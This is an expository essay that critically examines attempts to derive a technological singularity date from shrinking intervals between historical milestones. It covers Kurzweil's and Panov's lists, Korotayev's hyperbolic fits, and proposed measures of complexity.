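# Does the Acceleration of Complexity Predict a Technological Singularity? Objections, and the Role of Metasystem Transitions

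## The claim that history is speeding up toward a date

A technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technical change becomes so fast that it transforms human life beyond anything people can now foresee. Many arguments for a singularity start from the premise that artificially intelligent machines able to design better machines would set off a runaway process. Another argument is based on history and needs no premise about machines. It starts with milestones, the great turning points in the history of life and society, and the intervals between them.

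The intervals between major events become much shorter toward the present. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) plotted them on a chart that runs from the origin of life to the age of computers. The first complex cells appeared two billion years after the first life, while the World Wide Web appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. On logarithmic scales, where each step along an axis multiplies by ten, the points in between fall roughly on a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as a sign of one continuous acceleration, in which technology continues a process that biology began. Other writers extend the line until the intervals shrink to nothing, which in most versions happens in the first half of this century.

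Those writers also supplied most of the numbers. Theodore Modis, a physicist, compiled the list of milestones behind one of Kurzweil's charts, although he expects the acceleration to slow down. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, independently drew up a second list and calculated a date from it. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Andrey Korotayev (2018) fitted the same simple curve to both lists, and he interprets the resulting date as the point around which acceleration ends. In *Technological Singularity*, the AI researcher Alexey Potapov (2018) explains the pattern with the theory of metasystem transitions, in which evolution advances each time a new level of control appears over systems that were previously the highest level.

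### Why shrinking intervals can imply a date

Suppose one milestone comes 100 years after the last, the next comes 50 years later, and each interval after that is half as long as the one before. The total time elapsed is 150 years after two intervals, 175 after three, and 199.8 after ten, and it approaches 200 years without ever exceeding it. Infinitely many milestones would therefore fit into a finite time, and an observer who had lived through only the first few could already calculate the year on which the rest converge.

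The calculation depends on the shrink factor, α, which is how many times shorter each interval is than the one before it. Here α is 2. If α is constant and above 1, the intervals add up to a finite total, equal to the first interval multiplied by α/(α − 1). Intervals that start at 100 years add up to 200 years when α is 2 and 1,100 years when α is 1.1, so a small change in α can move the date a long way.

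Shrinking intervals alone do not imply a date. For example, intervals of 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and 20 years, which are 100 divided by one, two, three, four and five, also shrink toward zero if the pattern continues, and the first two match the earlier example. But their sum eventually exceeds any number of years, although it takes more than 12,000 milestones to pass 1,000. A history that followed this pattern would speed up forever without arriving at a date. To obtain a date, one has to show that the intervals shrink by a nearly constant factor and will keep doing so, which a handful of recent intervals cannot establish.

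### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

The same difference appears in the rate at which milestones arrive. In the halving example, the next interval is always half of the time left, so it is 100 years when 200 remain and 50 years when 100 remain. Milestones therefore arrive at a rate of 2 divided by the number of years left. This is hyperbolic growth, which has the form C/(t* − t), where C is a constant, t is the present date and t* is the singularity date. As t approaches t*, the rate grows without limit. In the other example, the rate settles into doubling about every 70 years, which is exponential growth.

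Under exponential growth, a quantity takes the same time to double at every stage. If it starts at 1 and doubles every ten years, it passes 1,000 after a century and a million after two centuries. It becomes enormous but is finite in every year, and no year is special. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time shrinks. A quantity that starts at 1, 100 years before the date when it would become infinite, doubles after 50 years, then after another 25 and another 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

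An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential, grows fastest at a midpoint called the inflection point, and then levels off at a ceiling. In the table, which compares the three curves, the exponential and the S-curve both begin with a doubling time of about ten years, and the S-curve has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
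| 50 | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| 75 | 181 | 4 | 153 |
| 99 | 955 | 100 | 489 |
| 99.99 | 1,023 | 10,000 | 506 |
| 100 | 1,024 | no value | 506 |
| 150 | 32,768 | no meaningful value | 970 |

For the first 50 years the exponential and the S-curve are almost the same, and an observer with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart. The hyperbola lags far behind the exponential and overtakes it only about five weeks before the end. Only the hyperbola has a singularity date, and its formula gives no meaningful values after that date.

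Kurzweil calls the acceleration of history exponential. He illustrates it with lily pads that cover less than 1 percent of a lake and, seven doublings later, cover all of it. The parable is a good warning about how suddenly exponential growth becomes visible, but it also describes an S-curve, because the pads stop spreading once they fill the lake.

Korotayev objects that an exponential function has no singularity and that a hyperbola fits the milestones much better. His curve is close to 2 divided by the years left, the same formula as in the halving example. It gives about one milestone per century when 200 years remain, and about one per millennium when 2,000 remain. He finds it odd that Kurzweil does not notice that his milestone chart has the same shape as the graph of 1/x he prints a few pages later to explain what mathematicians mean by a singularity. The criticism is mathematically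 fair, but Kurzweil does not claim that anything will become infinite. He writes in the same chapter that growth rates "will still be finite", only so extreme that they look vertical to people living through them. An exponential curve gives him no date, so he has to find one elsewhere.

### True and essential singularity

Potapov distinguishes a true singularity, in which growth becomes infinite at a finite date, from an essential singularity, in which growth stays finite but is large enough to make the leading systems far more complex than any that exist now. He readily gives up the true singularity, arguing that nothing in the current scientific picture of the world can be truly infinite and that extending one curve is not a sufficient reason to change that picture. His paper also appears in Logan and Braga's *AI and the Singularity* (2020), a collection of essays by advocates and sceptics.

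Some of those who take the hyperbolic curve most seriously warn that a trend toward a singularity does not mean the singularity will happen. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues place humanity within a few decades of the singular point but call that point "unattainable". They conclude that evolution must change its mode as the date approaches. On this reading, the curve is good evidence that a change is coming but poor evidence of what the change will be.

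The essential singularity is compatible with an S-curve. Potapov reasons that if the inflection point is still a few decades ahead, growth up to that point and the slower but still rapid growth after it would be enough to produce such a singularity. Whether the curve eventually flattens hardly matters on a human time scale. This position is much more defensible, but it depends on his judgement that no slowdown has begun, and Korotayev thinks one has.

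The word "essential" goes back to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann. His friend Stanisław Ulam, in a 1958 tribute, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Beyond it, human affairs as we know them could not continue. (In mathematics the term has a technical sense that does not apply to a simple hyperbola, and nobody in this debate uses it that way.)

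Von Neumann's remark is a loose definition, as Potapov admits. Many human affairs already differ greatly from those of 200 years ago, so by von Neumann's standard the singularity may already have happened. Potapov's own standard, systems "far more complex" than present ones, is just as vague until somebody specifies how to measure complexity and how much of it would count. Dropping the claim of infinite growth also makes the date harder to predict. A hyperbola gives an exact date, whereas an S-curve gives only a midpoint, which observers can locate with confidence only after they have passed it.

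### Where the date of 2045 comes from

The best-known date in the debate does not come from the milestones at all. Kurzweil calculated 2045 from the price of computing. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs the reasoning, which runs as follows:

1. A human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and ten billion brains together do about 10²⁶.
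2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy hardware that performs about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
3. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. One year's new hardware will therefore perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains. Special-purpose chips and idle machines on the internet could raise this to 10²⁹.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so that one year's new hardware will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
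5. Mere equality in the early 2030s is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence, but a billionfold excess is. Hence 2045.

The last step is the weakest. AI Impacts points out that a billionfold excess might serve as an upper bound, since something disruptive should surely have happened by then, but that Kurzweil gives no clear reason why equality would not already be disruptive. The calculation also compares the hardware produced in one year with all human brains, though this matters little if hardware lasts only a few years. Finally, the calculation covers only hardware. Kurzweil acknowledges that intelligence also needs software, and he expects the study of the brain to supply it in time.

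Kurzweil is less worried about the first step. He estimates that if his figure for the brain's capacity were a thousand times too low, the date would slip by only about eight years. Under exponential growth, an error in the starting point matters much less than an error in the doubling time. His later figures make the fourth step harder to defend because they require very short doubling times. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about thirteen years takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. Even from the more generous starting point, which includes the special chips and idle machines, it takes twenty doublings, or one every eight months. Kurzweil could assume this in 2005 because he expected the rate of exponential growth to increase as well.

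Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the first book appeared. He puts the doubling time at about sixteen months. At that pace, thirty doublings take forty years and twenty take almost twenty-seven, which would move the billionfold threshold to between about 2060 and the early 2070s, unless the doubling time shortens or spending rises far above a trillion dollars. He nevertheless writes that events have "kept on schedule" and does not change the 2045 date. He now expects human minds to have merged with AI and been extended millions of times over by that year, whereas the earlier book spoke of a year's hardware a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He also insists that "singularity" is a metaphor and does not imply infinite rates of change. He still stands by his forecast, according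 to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report of September 2026.

Kurzweil has a second date, 2029, for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test by conversing in text as a person would. Korotayev's curve for the Modis list also happens to become infinite in 2029. He treats the match as agreement with Kurzweil's most recent date for the singularity, but Kurzweil's 2029 forecast is for a different event.

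The price of computing and the spacing of milestones therefore support separate forecasts with separate dates. Errors in the milestone lists do not weaken the computing forecast, just as cheaper chips do not make the milestone curve more credible. Three questions remain about the milestones. Does the historical record justify a date at all? Can the intervals between milestones shrink suddenly from decades to days, as the end of a hyperbola would require? And if the date must be abandoned, how much can anyone still infer from the trend about the arrival of strong AI, meaning machines at least as capable as people in all intellectual work?

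## How a list of milestones becomes a singularity date

Calculating a singularity date from history requires choosing a list of dated milestones, a rule for converting the intervals between them into a rate of change, and a curve to extend. The arithmetic is simple, but some of these choices move the date by decades while hardly affecting how well the curve appears to fit.

### The two lists

Kurzweil's list, taken from Modis, has 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. Modis's own list began with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil dropped. The other list, Panov's, has 20 milestones. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) describes 19 of them, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950, and a Russian version of the paper adds the collapse of the communist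 bloc in 1991. The table pairs eight milestones from each list by rough date.

| Modis–Kurzweil list | Years before 2000 | Panov's list | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, formation of the Earth | 4 billion | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago |
| Cambrian explosion, plants colonize land | 430 million | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago |
| First primates, extinction of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | Mammals take over from the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago |
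| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 12,000–9,000 years ago |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | First industrial revolution, printing | 1450–1550 |
| Industrial revolution, steam engine | 225 | Second industrial revolution, steam and electricity | 1830–1840 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 1950 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | Collapse of the communist bloc, global information networks | 1991 |

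Pairing the milestones makes the two lists look more alike than they are. As Korotayev points out, only the origin of life has the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones, including the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, while Panov has seven, several of which mark new kinds of stone tools. Modis also freely groups events into single milestones. His milestone of 50 years ago includes the Second World War and Sputnik as well as the entries in the table.

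Neither list is precise. Panov concedes that there is no exact method for selecting milestones, and he estimates that the age of any of his milestones could change by up to 30 percent without harming the analysis. He is surely right about the overall shape of the curve, because the longest interval in the Modis–Kurzweil list is more than 100 million times the shortest, and a 30 percent error is negligible on that scale. But the singularity date may be more sensitive to such errors.

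### From intervals to rates

The first step is to divide one by the number of years from each milestone to the next. This gives the rate at which milestones occur. For example, Modis puts the industrial revolution in 1775 and modern physics in 1900, 125 years later, so the rate in 1775 is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year. Kurzweil had plotted the intervals themselves, which are the reciprocals of these rates. Panov plotted rates, and Korotayev follows him because a rate that rises toward infinity is easier to recognize than an interval that shrinks toward zero.

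The last milestone on a list has no rate because no milestone follows it, so 27 milestones yield 26 rates. In Panov's list, the 1991 milestone is used only to calculate the rate for 1950. Where Panov gives a range of dates, Korotayev uses the midpoint.

### Finding the date that fits best

The second step is to assume that the rate equals C/(t* − t)^β, where t is the date of a milestone, t* is the singularity date, and C and β are constants. If β is 1, the curve is a simple hyperbola. One picks a trial value of t*, say 2050, and calculates how many years before 2050 each milestone occurred. When the rates are plotted against these years with logarithmic scales on both axes, they should fall on a straight line. Least squares finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. One repeats this for other trial dates and keeps the date that gives the smallest error.

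Korotayev obtained the following results:

- Modis–Kurzweil list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003, with R² = 0.9989
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01, with R² = 0.9991

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve accounts for, so a value of 1 would be a perfect fit. Because both exponents are close to 1, Korotayev drops them and writes the curves as 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t). For the industrial revolution, the first formula gives 2.054/254, or 0.0081 milestones per year, almost exactly the observed 0.008. Other intervals fit less well. The step from the first mammals to the first flowering plants took 71 million years on Modis's dates, but the formula gives more than 100 million. A typical interval is about a fifth longer or shorter than the curve implies.

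An error of a fifth is small for a curve that covers 10 billion years, but R² makes the fit look better than it is. R² compares the errors with the total spread of the data, which is enormous, so almost any smooth curve that followed the intervals down from billions of years to decades would have an R² above 0.99.

The Russian scholar Sergey Tsirel (2020), in *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз*, tested this with invented lists. He let the ratio between neighbouring intervals vary at random from 1.45 to 10.25 in one list and from 1.26 to 13.86 in another. Neither the exponent nor the quality of the fit changed noticeably. In a third list, some intervals were longer than the ones before them, yet the exponent was still very close to 1 and the fit was only slightly worse. The intervals do have to shrink on average, but an R² near 1 is poor evidence that they shrink by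 a constant factor, which is what the forecast of a date requires.

### Exponential per milestone, hyperbolic per year

One can check Korotayev's objection to the word "exponential" by charting Kurzweil's milestones. They form a straight line when both axes are logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time before the present. A hyperbola also forms a straight line on such a chart, whereas an exponential does so when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.

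In his slides *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, Korotayev fits a hyperbola and an exponential to the Modis–Kurzweil rates. R² is 0.999 for the hyperbola and 0.28 for the exponential. The best exponential takes several hundred million years to double and gives a present-day rate of about one milestone every 140,000 years, which is far too low to describe modern history.

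Under hyperbolic growth, where the rate y equals C/(t* − t), y rises at a speed of y²/C. Doubling y therefore quadruples the speed at which it rises, while under exponential growth it would only double that speed.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether growth is measured per milestone or per year. When each interval is half as long as the last, the rate of change doubles with every milestone, so growth per milestone is exponential. But because the milestones come faster each time, growth per year is hyperbolic. Modis counts by milestone. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update of his original forecast, he calculates that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. Counting from 1995, the intervals are 13, 7 and 3 years, so they roughly halve each time and would shrink to zero in the early 2020s. Modis's exponential is therefore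 a hyperbola in time, with a singularity date, although he does not believe in the singularity and reports that none of the three milestones appeared.

Kurzweil's chart has years on its horizontal axis, so Korotayev's correction is right. But it refutes only an exponential with the same doubling time throughout history. A curve whose doubling time shortened for billions of years and then settled at, say, a decade would fit the same milestones almost as well, and it would never become infinite.

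### Panov's formula and the meaning of C

Panov had calculated a date before Korotayev did, by a somewhat different route. His formula is

t_n = t* − T/α^n

where t_n is the date of milestone number n, T is the total time from the first milestone to the singularity date, and α is the shrink factor. The numbering starts at zero with the origin of life, when the whole of T, about four billion years, is still left. Each further milestone divides the remaining time by α. If one plots the logarithm of the remaining time against n, the points should fall on a straight line, and the slope of the line gives α. Panov finds that α is 2.67, with an uncertainty of 0.15, and that t* is 2004, with an uncertainty of 15 years. Eighteen divisions by 2.67 are enough to bring four billion years down to less than a century.

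The formula also explains the constant C in Korotayev's equations. Let x be the time left at some milestone. At the next one, x/α is left, so the interval between them is x − x/α, which equals x(α − 1)/α. The rate is one divided by the interval:

rate = α/(α − 1) × 1/x

In a strictly geometric series, C is therefore α/(α − 1). If α is 2, C is also 2, as in the halving example. Korotayev's value of 2.054 for the Modis–Kurzweil list means a typical interval takes up 49 percent of the time left.

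For Panov's list, where α is 2.67, C should be 1.60, but Korotayev's fit gives 1.886. Part of the gap arises because real intervals shrink unevenly, which pushes C up. If the singularity date is 2027, the time left shrinks by an average factor of 2.65 per step, which implies a C of 1.61, while the actual intervals give an average C of 1.67. Most of the remaining gap comes from the fit's exponent of 1.01, which Korotayev drops. Over billions of years, using 1.01 instead of 1 has the same effect as letting C fall from 1.81 for the 1950 milestone to 1.51 for the origin of life. The figure of 1.886 is correct only with that exponent, so the simplified equation overstates how fast milestones arrive.

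C also depends on how the rates are calculated and dated, so the 2 in the numerator is not a fixed property of history. Korotayev assigns each rate to the milestone that opens the interval. Tsirel assigns it to the middle of the interval, when less time is left before the singularity, and C becomes (α + 1)/(2(α − 1)), or 1.10 for a shrink factor α of 2.67. In an appendix, Korotayev instead treats the number of milestones as a smoothly rising curve, which makes C equal to 1 divided by the natural logarithm of α, or 1.02 for the same α.

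The same goes for the shrink factor. Panov remarks that 2.67 is close to e, the base of natural logarithms (2.718), but he treats this as a curiosity. A longer list of milestones gives a smaller factor. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, a later version of Korotayev's paper, compares Panov's list with Leonid Grinin's list of technological milestones, which includes secondary ones and has almost twice as many since the invention of agriculture. The factor for Grinin's list is close to 1.65, the square root of e. A hyperbola still fits very well because, as Tsirel's algebra shows, doubling or halving the number of milestones in a geometric series changes the hyperbola's numerator but not its shape.

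### How far the date can move

The published dates differ by much more than one would expect from the R² values. Korotayev traces such calculations back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated two dates using two versions of his method. In 2001, a year before Modis published his list, Sergey Grinchenko, working in Russia, calculated a date for planetary evolution.

| Calculation | Milestones or data | Singularity date |
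|---|---|---|
| Adams, first version | Human history | 1921 |
| Grinchenko | Planetary evolution | 1981 |
| Panov | Panov's whole list | 2004 |
| Adams, second version | Human history | 2025 |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 |
| Korotayev | Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 |
| Panov's method, in Korotayev's slides | Human history from the Middle Palaeolithic | 2064 |

Four of these dates have already passed. That counts against anyone who expected the intervals between milestones to shrink to zero by then. It does not refute Grinchenko, who read the years after 1981 as a period of slowdown, or Korotayev, who takes his dates to mark a turning point.

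Panov's list has produced three different singularity dates. His own method gives 2004 for the whole list and 2064 if one drops the biological milestones and starts with the Middle Palaeolithic, the period of the Neanderthals. The second date is later because the time left before the singularity shrinks by a factor of only about 2.3 per step in the human part of the list, so more of it remains after the last milestone. The 60-year difference is awkward for a theory in which one law governs both biology and human history, since the human part should give the same year as the whole. Korotayev's method gives 2027 for almost the same milestone dates, which is outside Panov's margin of error of 15 years. That margin covers the uncertainty within one method, but not the effect of changing the method or the starting point.

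Repeating Korotayev's fit of the Modis–Kurzweil list with other singularity dates fixed in advance shows why the date moves so easily. R² is 0.9989 for 2029, 0.9988 for both 2010 and 2060, and 0.9984 for 2100. The 2100 fit has about 40 percent more squared error than the 2029 fit, but R² barely changes. Moving the date from 2029 to 2100 raises the time left until the singularity from 79 to 150 years at the 1950 milestone. At the invention of agriculture, it raises it from 11,029 to 11,100 years, less than 1 percent, and for the dinosaurs it makes no practical difference. The first 20 or so milestones determine the slope of the line and the value of C, and the last four or five determine the date.

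Tsirel argues that one could just as well choose milestones that cluster in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when railways, the telegraph, electric light and the new physics arrived close together. The resulting curves would look just as good, but they would place the singularity well in the past.

New milestones can move the date too. The equation 2.054/(2029 − t) puts the next milestones after 1995 in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, and gives a rate of roughly one a year by the end of 2026. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, which uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, Modis (2026) recognizes only one after 1995, artificial intelligence, which he dates to 2023. Adding it to the old list as a 28th milestone and repeating the fit moves the best-fit date from 2029 to the late 2040s. A single judgement about recent history can therefore shift the result by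 almost twenty years, even though the data span 10 billion years. Someone who counted several milestones since 1995 could bring the date forward again.

Modis also shows that the rates do not have to lead to a singularity date. He starts the same way, using one divided by the interval to measure how much complexity each milestone added. But he then plots the results against milestone number and fits a bell-shaped curve, the growth rate of an S-curve. The fit has an R² of 0.98 and peaks between the internet and artificial intelligence. The curve puts the next cluster of milestones around 2050, whereas in an earlier update he expected a cluster that included AI around 2033. So his forecasts are sensitive to the latest milestone as well.

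The most distant date comes from a list that does not accelerate. Dobrolyubov, in *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, considers only transformations in the structure of society since the Neolithic and finds them evenly spaced, 1,893 years apart. His formula for the date of the nth transformation is T(n) = −11,214 + 1,893n, which puts the eighth, the transition to a single global society, in AD 3930. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor for a change in the nature of society, not for a point at which something becomes infinite, so his date is not a direct alternative to the others. But it does show how much the result depends on the kind of event one counts.

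### What the agreement between the lists is worth

Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts when he first saw the calculations, but he changed his mind because Modis's and Panov's lists led to nearly the same equation. He still has many complaints about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their milestones.

Modis, in Geneva, and Panov, in Moscow, compiled their lists independently. Panov first read Modis's paper in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis relied on Western works in English. Of the 30 works that Panov consulted for his Russian paper, 18 were by Russian scientists and 9 were Russian translations, and Modis used none of the 30. Panov's English version added some articles from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also used, so Korotayev kept to the dates in the Russian version. Neither compiler had tried to fit the equation that Korotayev later applied.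 Korotayev is also impressed that world population followed a curve of the same form until the early 1970s.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that one man adjusted his list until it gave the desired result. It is much weaker evidence for the equation, because most of the agreement follows from the intervals shrinking by a roughly constant factor. Any list with that property will give an exponent near 1 and an R² near 1, as Tsirel's invented lists did. C can't vary much either. Shrink factors between 2 and 3 give a C between 2 and 1.5, so the two lists could shrink at considerably different rates and still produce similar equations. On Korotayev's dates, the rates do differ, with an average factor of about 2.1 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 2.65 for Panov's.

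Korotayev is most cautious about the agreement between 2027 and 2029, and he allows that it involves a good deal of coincidence. It is also less surprising than it looks. In a geometric series, the time from the last milestone to the singularity equals the last interval divided by α − 1. For shrink factors between 2 and 3, this is between half of the last interval and all of it. The Modis–Kurzweil list ends in 1995 after an interval of 45 years, which puts the singularity between about 2018 and 2040. Panov's ends in 1991 after 41 years, which puts it between about 2012 and 2032. Both lists were made around 2000, and each has its latest milestone in the 1990s and the one before it around 1950, so their dates were bound to be close.

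The common equation shows that two people who did not know of each other's work both arrived at intervals that shrink by a factor of between two and three per step, from billions of years down to decades. That is still remarkable and needs an explanation, whether in history itself or in the way people choose important events, but it is not a second measurement of the singularity date.

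## What is being measured when complexity is said to grow

The fitted curves describe how often milestones occur, but those who fit them usually treat them as curves of complexity. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2023) labels an axis "frequency of phase transitions per year" and then, without any new measurement, calls the same numbers the rate of global complexity growth. Converting milestone frequency into complexity growth requires an assumption about how much complexity each milestone adds, and Modis and Korotayev make different assumptions.

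### Modis's unit of complexity

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it hopeless to measure the complexity of human society in absolute terms, so he looks for a relative measure. He defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He finds this intuitively obvious, since a milestone matters more if it adds more complexity or if its results last longer before the next upheaval. He then assumes that all the milestones on his final list are equally important, which gives

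ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the complexity a milestone adds, ΔT is the number of years to the next one, and I is the importance, which is the same for all of them.

For example, Modis dates the internet to 1995 and artificial intelligence to 2023, 28 years later. If I is 1, the internet added 1/28, or about 0.036, units of complexity. The domestication of fire came about 433,000 years before the next milestone on his list, so it added about 0.0000023 units. By this measure, the internet added more than 15,000 times as much complexity as fire did. The calculation uses only the time between milestones, since the complexity each one adds is I divided by the number of years until the next.

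A milestone's complexity therefore depends on what happens after it. Modis had earlier expected AI by 2033, 38 years after the internet milestone, which would have made the internet's contribution 0.026 units. AI came ten years sooner, so the internet's contribution rose by more than a third, although nothing about the internet of 1995 had changed. If Modis had accepted an acquaintance's suggestion that Facebook, founded in 2004, also belonged on the list, the internet's contribution would have tripled to 0.11. AI has no measured value yet, because nobody knows when the next milestone will come.

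The calculated growth in complexity depends mostly on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. Modis defends this assumption by saying that he keeps only the most important milestones, distilled from 128 candidates. But if fire was 15,000 times as important as the internet, the same formula would give both the same increase in complexity, and we cannot tell from the dates which assumption is right.

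### Counting milestones

Panov, Korotayev and the Russian researcher Alexey Fomin measure complexity more simply, by counting the milestones so far (n), so fire and the internet each add one level. The figure 1/28 appears in this system too. For Modis it is the amount of complexity the internet added, but for Korotayev it would be the rate at which complexity grew after 1995, in milestones per year. When the intervals between milestones halve, Modis's total roughly doubles with each milestone, while the count from the same dates rises by one.

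The fitted hyperbola gives the speed at which n grows:

dn/dt = C/(t* − t)

To find n itself, let x be the time left, t* − t. Each passing year reduces x by one, so dn/dx = −C/x. The function whose slope is 1/x is the natural logarithm, and therefore

n = A − C ln(t* − t)

where A is a constant that sets the starting point. For Panov's list, Korotayev reports Fomin's result that A is ln T/ln α, where T is the four billion years since life began. With Panov's shrink factor of 2.67, A is 22.5 and C is 1.02. The table shows the count that follows from these values if the singularity date is 2027.

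| Time left | Milestones so far (n) |
|---|---|
| 4 billion years | 0 |
| 1 billion years | 1.4 |
| 1 million years | 8.4 |
| 10,000 years | 13.1 |
| 100 years | 17.8 |
| 1 year | 22.5 |
| 1 day | 28.5 |
| 1 second | 40.1 |

The formula fits the list well, giving 18.9 for 1991, the date of the milestone that Panov numbers 19. But the count rises very slowly over almost all of history, with only 1.4 milestones in the first three billion years. Each tenfold reduction in the time left before the singularity date adds 2.3 milestones. One second before that date the total is only about 40, and it does not reach 100 until less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a second remains.

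"Infinite complexity" at the singularity date therefore means infinitely many events, each of which a historian would consider as important as the invention of agriculture. It does not mean that any organism, machine or society would have infinitely many parts or unlimited abilities.

### Independent measures

The claim that complexity is heading for a singularity would be much stronger if some quantity measured independently of the milestone lists followed the same curve. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2014) notes that biologists cannot agree on a measure of complexity. Some use genome size and others the number of cell types. Counting genes ranks humans, with about 22,300, below bananas (37,000) and apples (57,000).

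Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, proposes measuring complexity by energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per unit of time and mass. The Sun, for example, gives off about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is about 2 ergs per second per gram.

| System | Age (billion years) | Ergs per second per gram |
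|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 12 | 0.5 |
| Sun | 5 | 2 |
| Plants | 3 | 900 |
| Animals | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Human society | 0 | 500,000 |

These averages rise steadily, but individual cases fit the trend less well. By Chaisson's figures, a star ten times as massive as the Sun reaches 600 while it fuses hydrogen and 4,000 while it fuses oxygen, more than four times the value for plants. Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, puts modern technological society at about 3 million and a jet aircraft at about 30 million, which would make the aircraft ten times as complex as the society that builds it.

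Energy rate density is also a poor guide to which living things are more complex, though it does separate most of them from the Sun. Makarieva, Nefiodov and Li (2020), in *Life's Energy and Information*, found no systematic rise in it over the course of evolution. Most organisms use between 1 and 10 watts per kilogram, or 10,000 to 100,000 of Chaisson's units. Chaisson had given primitive plant life a value of only about 0.1 watts per kilogram. Makarieva and colleagues trace this figure to dividing the energy of all photosynthesis by the mass of all plants, most of which is inactive wood. They compare this to dividing the energy use of birds by the mass of their nests. Phytoplankton, tiny drifting ocean plants, have no wood and use about 10 watts per kilogram, the same as the human brain.

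It also doesn't give a singularity date. A hyperbola through the table's values for animals and society becomes infinite about 43 million years from now, but it makes the value for plants almost eight times too high. If farming began 10,000 years ago, a hyperbola through Chaisson's values for early farmers (about 100,000) and modern technological society becomes infinite in a little over 300 years. Any two points allow such a curve, so neither date means much. According to *An Economy Viewed as a Far-from-Equilibrium System*, Chaisson finds that energy rate density rises sharply in a complex system and then tapers off, which looks more like a series of S-curves than a hyperbola. Chaisson uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, and he considers the approaching technological one "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones.

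Another possible measure is the number of nested levels of organization. On Modis's dates, simple cells appeared 4 billion years ago, complex cells (which contain the descendants of free-living bacteria) 2 billion years ago, and multicellular life 1 billion years ago. Colonies of multicellular animals followed roughly 500 million years ago. Each date is half the one before, a pattern that would have produced infinitely many levels by now had it continued. But the insect societies that Tsirel dates to the late Jurassic or the Cretaceous are also groups of multicellular animals, and there is no clear level above them apart from human institutions. The number of levels rises in rare steps and does not imply a date for a singularity.

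The number of neurons does not rise steadily either. A roundworm has 302, a fruit fly about 140,000 and a human about 86 billion, but an African elephant has about three times as many as a human. Twelve of the 27 milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list fall within the last 106,000 years, during which human brains have not grown. The number of neurons therefore cannot explain why milestones come fastest in this period, and it provides no date for a singularity.

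The number of transistors per processor has risen most steadily. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, which is one doubling every two years. But that growth is exponential, so it implies no singularity date, and the record covers only about half a century.

### One series or several

Even a good measure of complexity would not justify putting milestones from different processes on a single curve. Tsirel argues that geological history cannot be part of the series. Life has changed the air and the rocks, while volcanoes, drifting continents and meteorites have changed life, and he sees no steady direction in this mutual influence. The Earth's own long-term trends, such as the cooling of its core, have slowed so much that random and cyclical changes almost hide them.

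In his 2023 slides, Korotayev calculates that the rate of major changes in the universe has fallen in inverse proportion to the time since the Big Bang. He therefore keeps the cosmic series separate from the biological and social one. The slowdown is a fair objection to the Modis–Kurzweil list, which begins with the Milky Way, although the Milky Way is only one of its 27 entries.

Biology and society are harder to separate. Tsirel concedes that one can join their milestones numerically, but he thinks a hyperbola can fit such uneven intervals whether or not the combined series means anything. In his view, society is not a continuation of biological evolution. Humans have reversed the long rise in the number of species and replaced rich ecosystems with near monocultures, and he compares human civilization to a tumour that the biosphere has produced. He suspects that AI and genetic engineering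 may do the same to social evolution. The comparison is harsh, but it reveals a real defect in the count. The invention of agriculture adds one to n, just as the Cambrian explosion does, however many species farming later destroys.

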